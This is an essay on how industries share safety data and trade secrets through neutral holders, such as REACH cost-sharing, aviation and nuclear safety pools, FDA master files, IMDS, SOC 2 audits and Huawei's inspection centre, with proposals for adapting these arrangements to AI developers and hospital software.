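The EU's chemicals regulation, known as REACH, requires firms that register the same substance to submit most of their safety data jointly, even if they are direct competitors. Since 2007, firms that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year have had to register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and they can't legally sell it in the EU without a registration.

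The regulation is strictest about tests on vertebrate animals. A firm that needs such a test must first find out whether one already exists, and can't repeat it if it does. The owner has to share the results in return for part of the cost, and the two sides must make every effort to set that share in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. If they can't agree, the newcomer can ask the agency for permission to refer to the tests. The owner can then claim the newcomer's share of the cost in a national court.

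Suppose six firms split the €600,000 cost of a set of tests, paying €100,000 each. When a seventh firm registers the substance, an equal share falls to about €86,000, and the first six should each get about €14,000 back. Without refunds, the early firms would pay too much, and each would have a reason to wait for others to go first.

In practice, many firms quarrelled over the price of access. Small firms complained that the companies leading a registration charged high fees and didn't explain what the fees covered. In 2016, the European Commission responded with a rule that requires firms to itemise their costs, separate data costs from administrative costs, and provide a way to refund earlier members. The rule made prices easier to challenge, but disputing a fee may still cost a small importer more than paying it.

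Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, firms have compiled safety files on thousands of substances and avoided some duplicate animal tests. Although firms are required to submit this data, the European Chemicals Agency has found gaps in many of the files it has checked. A firm can submit some information separately if sharing it would cause substantial commercial harm, and competitors can appoint a trustee to handle sensitive details such as sales volumes or the exact composition of a product. These measures protect trade secrets reasonably well without hiding who the participants are.

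### Which conditions carry over to AI

Four features recur across these pools, though not every pool protects firms from punishment.

| Pool | Holder that doesn't compete | Limits on other uses | Protection from punishment | What a firm must do to get access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS | MITRE | Systemic safety work only | Yes, by rule | Contribute data |
| PARTS | MITRE | Studies that all members approve | Indirect, through anonymous results | Join; published studies are open to all |
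| INPO | INPO, which the operators fund | Confidential to the industry and, in part, its regulator | No; a bad rating can raise premiums | Join and accept inspections |
| eTOX | Lhasa Limited | Research on drug safety | Not a major issue | Take part in the project |
| REACH | A trustee, where firms appoint one | Mainly registration | No | Pay a share of the cost |

AI developers could fairly easily have an organization that doesn't compete with them hold their safety data, as airlines do with MITRE and nuclear operators do with INPO. The Frontier Model Forum, like INPO, is already funded by its members. But the organization would need the expertise to interpret the data. MITRE has to understand flight recordings, and INPO borrows people who run reactors. An AI pool would need staff who can tell a harmless oddity from a serious failure, and most such people work for the developers.

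A ban on using shared data for anything except safety is harder for AI firms to copy. A recording of a rushed landing doesn't help a rival airline sell tickets, so the rival has little reason to misuse it. But when an AI firm uses shared data to fix a flaw in its model, which the ban would allow, it also improves its product. The rule would be clearer for information that has little use except safety, such as a description of how a safeguard failed.

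Protection from punishment seems to matter most when a report depends on someone's honesty. If a pilot nearly lands on the wrong runway and nobody else notices, only the pilot can report it. An INPO team inspects the nuclear plant itself, so its findings can affect the plant's insurance premium without discouraging the next visit. An AI pool could similarly give some protection to a developer that volunteers a near miss, while allowing a poor result from an outside inspection to have consequences. The protection should also cover the engineer who files the report, because a developer that fires its staff for speaking up won't have much to share, even if it promises not to blame its rivals.

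Making access depend on contributions works well among airlines because they all fly similar aircraft to the same airports. It works less well if one AI developer is far ahead and expects to learn little from the rest. REACH instead lets firms pay for access. A developer that spends €600,000 on testing for a dangerous capability could recover part of the cost from rivals that use the results. The results would have to concern something the rivals' models have in common, such as the same open-source component, because a test of one developer's model doesn't show that another's is safe. The developers would also have to limit how they share the test questions, which might otherwise end up in training data.

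Anonymity is probably the hardest feature for AI developers to copy. PARTS can require at least three carmakers in every category because carmakers are fairly numerous and each sells many kinds of vehicle. The Frontier Model Forum has six members. If only two of them sell a model that can operate a computer, a report about such a model fails the three-firm rule, and in a group this small even a total can identify a firm. INPO's approach looks more realistic. Its members know whose failure they are discussing but are not allowed to use it against each other. Competition law would limit what AI developers could discuss, and they would need a good reason to accept the embarrassment. Nuclear operators have one because they pay for each other's accidents. AI developers could create a similar incentive by insuring each other, though a firm with a good safety record might not want to share even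 a cautious rival's losses.

AI products also change much faster than cars. The PARTS study published in August 2026 covers cars built no later than July 2023. That delay is acceptable because most of those cars are still on the road. An AI model from three years ago may have no users left, so a pool that took as long to report on individual models would mostly describe models no longer in use. Developers would need quick warnings about particular flaws, more like INPO's incident notices. Statistics that take years to compile could still help answer questions that apply to many generations of models, such as which type of safeguard works best.

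Short product lives make sharing easier because old data loses some of its commercial value. In eTOX, companies could more easily share data on compounds they had given up on. An AI developer could likewise contribute the full test results and incident records of models it has retired. It would have to leave out training methods it still uses, but an account of how the old model dropped decimal points wouldn't reveal much about the new one.

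AI also lacks the kind of outside records that PARTS uses. The police record crashes whoever made the car, and the car's identification number shows what equipment it had. Hospitals record medication errors too, but those records may not identify the model the software was using, let alone the version. If they did, a neutral body could adapt the PARTS method to estimate how many dosing errors a decimal-point checker prevents. It might compare dosing errors with misspelled patient names, which the checker can't prevent. Suppose products with the checker have 30 dosing errors for every 100 misspelled names, while products without it have 80. The checker would then seem to prevent about 62% of dosing errors, as long as the two groups of products were otherwise similar.

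The developers couldn't do this study alone, because hospitals and the firms that sell them software have most of the records of what went wrong. An AI safety pool with only developers as members would have the same kind of gap that ASIAS had over Washington, where the Army flew the helicopters but wasn't part of the programme.

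## How suppliers in other industries inform customers and inspectors

The hospital-software firm buys from the developer and doesn't compete with it. It has to decide whether the model is safe to build on, and it can do that without learning how to train one. Buyers in several older industries are in the same position, because their suppliers keep their production methods secret.

| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | What the customer gets |
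|---|---|---|
| Drug master file | A regulator | Permission to rely on a file it can't read |
| IMDS, the car industry's materials database | The supplier and the database | A list of ingredients, some of them masked |
| SOC 2 report | An auditor | The auditor's account of the supplier's security |
| Huawei's inspection centre in Britain | Security-cleared staff on the supplier's premises | The inspectors' findings, without the source code |

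### Drug master files

A company that makes tablets often buys the active ingredient from another firm. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the tablets, it wants to know how the supplier makes the ingredient. The supplier may not want its customer to know, since the customer could take the recipe to someone cheaper. So the supplier puts the details in a *drug master file* and sends it to the FDA in confidence. FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989) sets out the procedure:

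1. The supplier submits the file. The FDA checks its format and gives it a number, but doesn't review the technical contents yet.
2. The supplier sends the FDA a letter that allows it to consult the file for a particular customer, and gives the customer a copy.
3. The customer puts the letter in its own application. Only then does the FDA review the file.
4. If the FDA finds a problem, it explains the details to the supplier. The customer learns only the general subject.
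5. The supplier corrects the file and tells the customer that it has done so.

The FDA approves the medicine but never approves or disapproves the master file. If the supplier changes anything in the file, it must notify every authorised customer in writing, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw.

The wording of the letter can decide whether an application succeeds. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a supplier's file lists two factories and the customer buys from only one. The FDA assumes that the customer uses everything in the file, so it turns down the application because nobody has inspected the other factory. The supplier then writes a new letter naming the right factory, and the application succeeds.

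*New FDA Guidance on Completeness Assessements* explains that a supplier of an active ingredient pays a one-time fee when it first lets a generic drug application rely on its file. The fee is $109,899 for fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The procedure does reveal a little information. The FDA publishes a list of the files it has received, so rivals can see who has filed, and a customer might guess something from the general subject of a problem. But suppliers evidently trust the FDA with their secrets, since it has received tens of thousands of these files.

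It's harder to say how well this protects patients, because a supplier can't report a danger it hasn't noticed. In November 2011, the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, to increase output and reduce costs. According to FDA's warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), the company didn't adequately consider whether the change could create toxic impurities. Some of its valsartan turned out to contain NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Test charts from 2012 showed an unidentified peak about where NDMA would appear, and the company told inspectors that it had dismissed such a peak as noise. It investigated only in June 2018, after a customer complained about an unknown peak.

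The warning letter doesn't mention a master file, so this isn't evidence that an FDA reviewer overlooked the carcinogen in one. It does suggest that customers should keep testing what they buy, even when a regulator has read the recipe. European regulators also learned of the problem from a manufacturer, according to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), a report by the European Medicines Agency. (The agency considers the cancer risk at the levels found very low.)

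Customers may struggle to find out more for themselves. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), one drug industry association says information from suppliers could flow better and asks for a rule requiring some suppliers to tell customers more. Another complains that suppliers limit which documents auditors may read, make several customers visit together, or charge for access, for example £5,000 to enter a site.

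### A master file for an AI model

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a similar file for AI models. The developer of a general-purpose model would send the FDA confidential information about it, and firms that build medical devices on the model could refer to the file in their applications. A lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive compares the developer to a gel capsule manufacturer that wants to keep its ingredients secret.

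Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical tests and the developer's commitments about updates. Such a file would be more useful than the documentation EU law requires developers to give deployers, which need not include safety test results. If the developer had recorded the decimal-point flaw, an FDA reviewer could ask the hospital-software firm how its product catches such errors. As with Johnson's two factories, the developer's letter would have to specify which version of the model the firm uses.

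The plan is at an early stage. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is for discussion only, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. Filing would also be voluntary. A firm that sells drug ingredients has a strong reason to file, because its customers need the FDA's approval before they can sell their products. A general-purpose AI developer earns most of its money outside medical devices, so it might not file.

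The FDA would also read the file only if the software counts as a medical device. A function that recommends doses may well qualify, but one that drafts discharge letters may not, and then the file would have no application to support.

A more basic objection comes from FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* (2024), which bars most biological medicines, such as proteins made in living cells, from relying on a master file for the active substance once the maker applies for a licence. These products can be very sensitive to small changes in manufacturing, so the FDA considers it generally impractical for a company to confirm the quality of the substance without complete knowledge of the process and control over it.

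An AI model seems closer to a biological product than to a simple chemical, because a small change in training can alter its behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss. If the FDA applied the same reasoning to AI, the hospital-software firm would need to know and control how the developer trains the model, and hardly any customer could get such terms. But the firm can run thousands of questions through its finished product fairly cheaply. That is a decent argument for allowing AI master files, as long as the firm also tests the product thoroughly.

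### Masked ingredients in the car industry

Carmakers need to know what their parts contain, partly because EU law restricts substances such as lead and mercury in cars. But a firm that makes paint or rubber seals may regard the formula as a trade secret. The industry handles this through a shared database, the International Material Data System (IMDS).

A supplier enters a data sheet for each part, listing its materials and the substances in each, with their proportions. It sends the sheet to its customer, which can reject it or include it in the sheet for a larger part, and so on up to the carmaker. The supplier can mask some substances, but none on the industry's common list, which IMDS's *Global Automotive Declarable Substance List (GADSL)* describes as a combination of carmakers' requirements. Suppliers must report some listed substances above a threshold. Others are banned in certain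 applications and must be reported in all others.

One of two ways to mask a substance is to enter a *wildcard*, or "joker", in place of its name. IMDS warns suppliers when wildcards might make up more than 10% of a material, counting each one at the top of its range. If a coating has one hidden ingredient at 3–6% and another at 2–5%, the system counts 11% and issues a warning, even though the true total might be 7%.

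According to APA Engineering, a company that sells compliance services, whenever the list changes, suppliers must recheck all their active data sheets for wildcards that hide a newly listed substance, and resubmit any sheets that contain one. The committee that runs IMDS therefore recommends the other method, which is to name the substance in the database but mark it as confidential so that customers can't see the name.

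The main burden on suppliers is staff time. They also give away some information, because a competitor that sees 92% of a formula may be able to guess the rest, or can buy the part and have a laboratory analyse it. It's hard to tell how much IMDS has done to keep dangerous substances out of cars, since the law would have pushed carmakers to remove them anyway. The sheets are only as reliable as the information suppliers enter, but a carmaker that doubts a sheet can also have a laboratory analyse the part.

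An AI version would let the developer mask anything in its documentation except items on an agreed list. Hattingh's proposal to forbid trade-secret redactions of certain safety information is similar, though it concerns catastrophic risks. A list for hospital software might include any known fault that causes tenfold dosing errors, any patient group for whom the model performs noticeably worse, and any change to the model. The rule for substances forbidden only in some applications is worth copying too. For example, the list might require a developer to disclose that it updates a model without notice, and forbid using such a model for dosing.

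The confidential option could be even more useful. Developers could give a neutral body full descriptions of their models' known faults, with some masked from customers. If hospitals later learned that misread tables were dangerous and added them to the list, the body could search the masked entries and warn the customers of every developer that had already recorded the fault.

Unlike a chemical, though, a fault in a model has no fixed identity. One developer might write "drops decimal points in tables" and another "occasional formatting errors" for the same fault, so the neutral body would need people who could recognise the match. A developer also can't disclose a fault it hasn't found, whatever a list requires.

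### SOC 2 reports

A business that stores data with an online service wants to know how well the service protects that data, but a full account of the defences would also help attackers. As a compromise, an independent accounting firm can examine the defences against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and describe its findings in a *SOC 2 report* (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls).

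The service first describes its system and its *controls*, such as a rule that a manager must approve every new account with access to customers' data. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed as of a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every report covers security, and the service can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

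Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. They see the auditor's opinion, the description of the system and, in a Type 2 report, each test and its result, including failures. They don't see the underlying logs or settings. The report also lists what customers have to do themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

An audit typically costs a small company tens of thousands of dollars and takes a lot of staff time, but the company can use one report to answer the same questions from hundreds of customers. All of those customers, including any that are also competitors, learn from the report which controls failed.

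SOC 2 reports are useful but limited evidence of security. The password manager LastPass had been through SOC 2 audits before attackers stole copies of its customers' encrypted password vaults in 2022. Auditors test particular controls and don't promise that nobody will get in, so the theft doesn't show that they did a bad job. They also work from samples. If managers failed to approve 5% of new accounts, an auditor who checked 25 accounts at random would have a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

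The hospital-software firm could use a similar report on how the developer manages its model. For example, an auditor might check 25 updates and report that customers got advance notice of 23. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* suggests some things to examine, including controls on access to models, controls on the integrity of updates, and any formal procedures the developer has for attacking its own models to find weaknesses.

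Such a report would show whether the developer follows its procedures, but not whether the model is safe. A developer could review every complaint about a wrong dose within five days, get a clean report from the auditor, and still sell a model that drops decimal points. The firm should therefore check which controls the auditor tested, because a developer that commits to very little can easily get a clean report.

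### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in British phone networks, and the British government worried that the equipment might be insecure. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury so that people trusted by the government could examine its products.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains that the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, supervised the work. Outside accountants checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

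Huawei gave the centre its source code, and the staff searched it for flaws. They reported the flaws to Huawei, which was supposed to fix them. They also gave the NCSC and the phone companies the information they needed to manage the risks, but the phone companies didn't get the source code. The public got an annual report. There is no well-known case of the centre leaking Huawei's code, though its staff must have known about many unfixed flaws that would have been useful to an attacker.

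The inspection centre was strict with Huawei even though the company funded it. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. In one product, the staff found 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption software, so fixing a flaw in it could mean finding and replacing dozens of copies. The board didn't think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws* that the board could offer only "limited assurance" that the risks were manageable.

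The centre also had trouble showing that the code it inspected was the code in use. Phone networks run finished files that Huawei built from its source code, and the centre needed reproducible builds to match the two reliably. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the NCSC's aim of having such builds for every product used in Britain, so that the centre could routinely check the installed file against its own. The aim had still not been met in 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened.

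Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. By 2020, the board had seen nothing to make it confident the programme would succeed, according to Converge Digest, and it had dealt with a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) noted progress on matching files and fixing particular flaws, but found no overall improvement in 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected. The inspectors were good at finding problems and the government could publish the results, but this was not enough to make Huawei write good software.

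In July 2020, the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. US sanctions had restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and the NCSC thought this would make the company's future products too hard to vouch for.

A similar centre for AI would be a permanent version of the embedded assessments METR has begun. Developers would pay for it, a government board would supervise it, and deployers such as the hospital-software firm would receive its findings. The Huawei centre's board seems especially worth copying because it published criticism that Huawei would probably have preferred to keep private.

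Checking that the inspected product is the one in use should be easier for an AI model in some ways. The weights are a file that inspectors can hash, and attestation from an enclave could show that the developer is serving the same weights. Finding faults by reading the weights is much harder than by reading source code. An engineer can point to an unsafe line of code and explain the problem, but nobody can yet read billions of weights and spot a tendency to drop decimal points. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on tests, training records and conversations with staff.

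### Limits, updates and uses

Drug regulators can set a numerical limit on an impurity. After the valsartan case, European regulators decided that impurities of that kind should generally add no more than 1 in 100,000 to a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. If there is too little data on an impurity to set a specific limit, the default is 18 nanograms a day, according to the EMA report. In a daily dose of 320 milligrams, that is about 56 parts per billion, which a laboratory can check.

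AI models have no settled limit of this kind. Suppose regulators allowed one tenfold dosing error per 100,000 questions. To be 95% confident that a model met this limit, a tester would need about 300,000 answers without such an error. If a pharmacist took three minutes to check each answer, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about eight pharmacists working for a year. Regulators might do better to set a looser limit for the model and require separate software to catch implausible doses. Until someone sets a limit, an FDA reviewer, an auditor and an inspector could disagree about whether the same error rate is acceptable.

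Models also change much more often than most drug ingredients. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns in *Foundation Model Versioning* that suppliers may update models without telling customers or letting them stay on an old version. In *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, FINOS recommends that customers use their contracts to ask for version numbers, release notes and notice of new versions.

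Some suppliers make changes fairly easy to detect. According to Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, when the company updates certain models it hosts, the web address stays the same but the model's identifier in each reply changes. The hospital-software firm could record the identifier and, when it changes, stop giving dosing advice until someone has tested the new version. But if updates came monthly and the firm tested each one with 3,000 questions, marking the answers would take 1,800 hours a year, roughly a full-time job for a pharmacist.

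The FDA is looking for ways to reduce this burden. It already lets device makers describe some planned changes in advance, so that they don't have to apply again for each one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering such plans for generative AI and has asked how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model. A device maker can hardly describe in advance an update that the model's developer hasn't yet designed.

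The danger also depends on what the customer does with the model. According to Hall Render, the FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious a mistake would be. The decimal-point flaw is a nuisance in a program that summarises hospital budgets, but could kill someone in a program that recommends doses. The developer might record the flaw as minor because it doesn't know that the hospital-software firm's users routinely paste in dose tables, and the firm doesn't know about the flaw. A regulator that reads both the developer's file and the firm's application is well placed to make the connection, without either company having to show the other its secrets.
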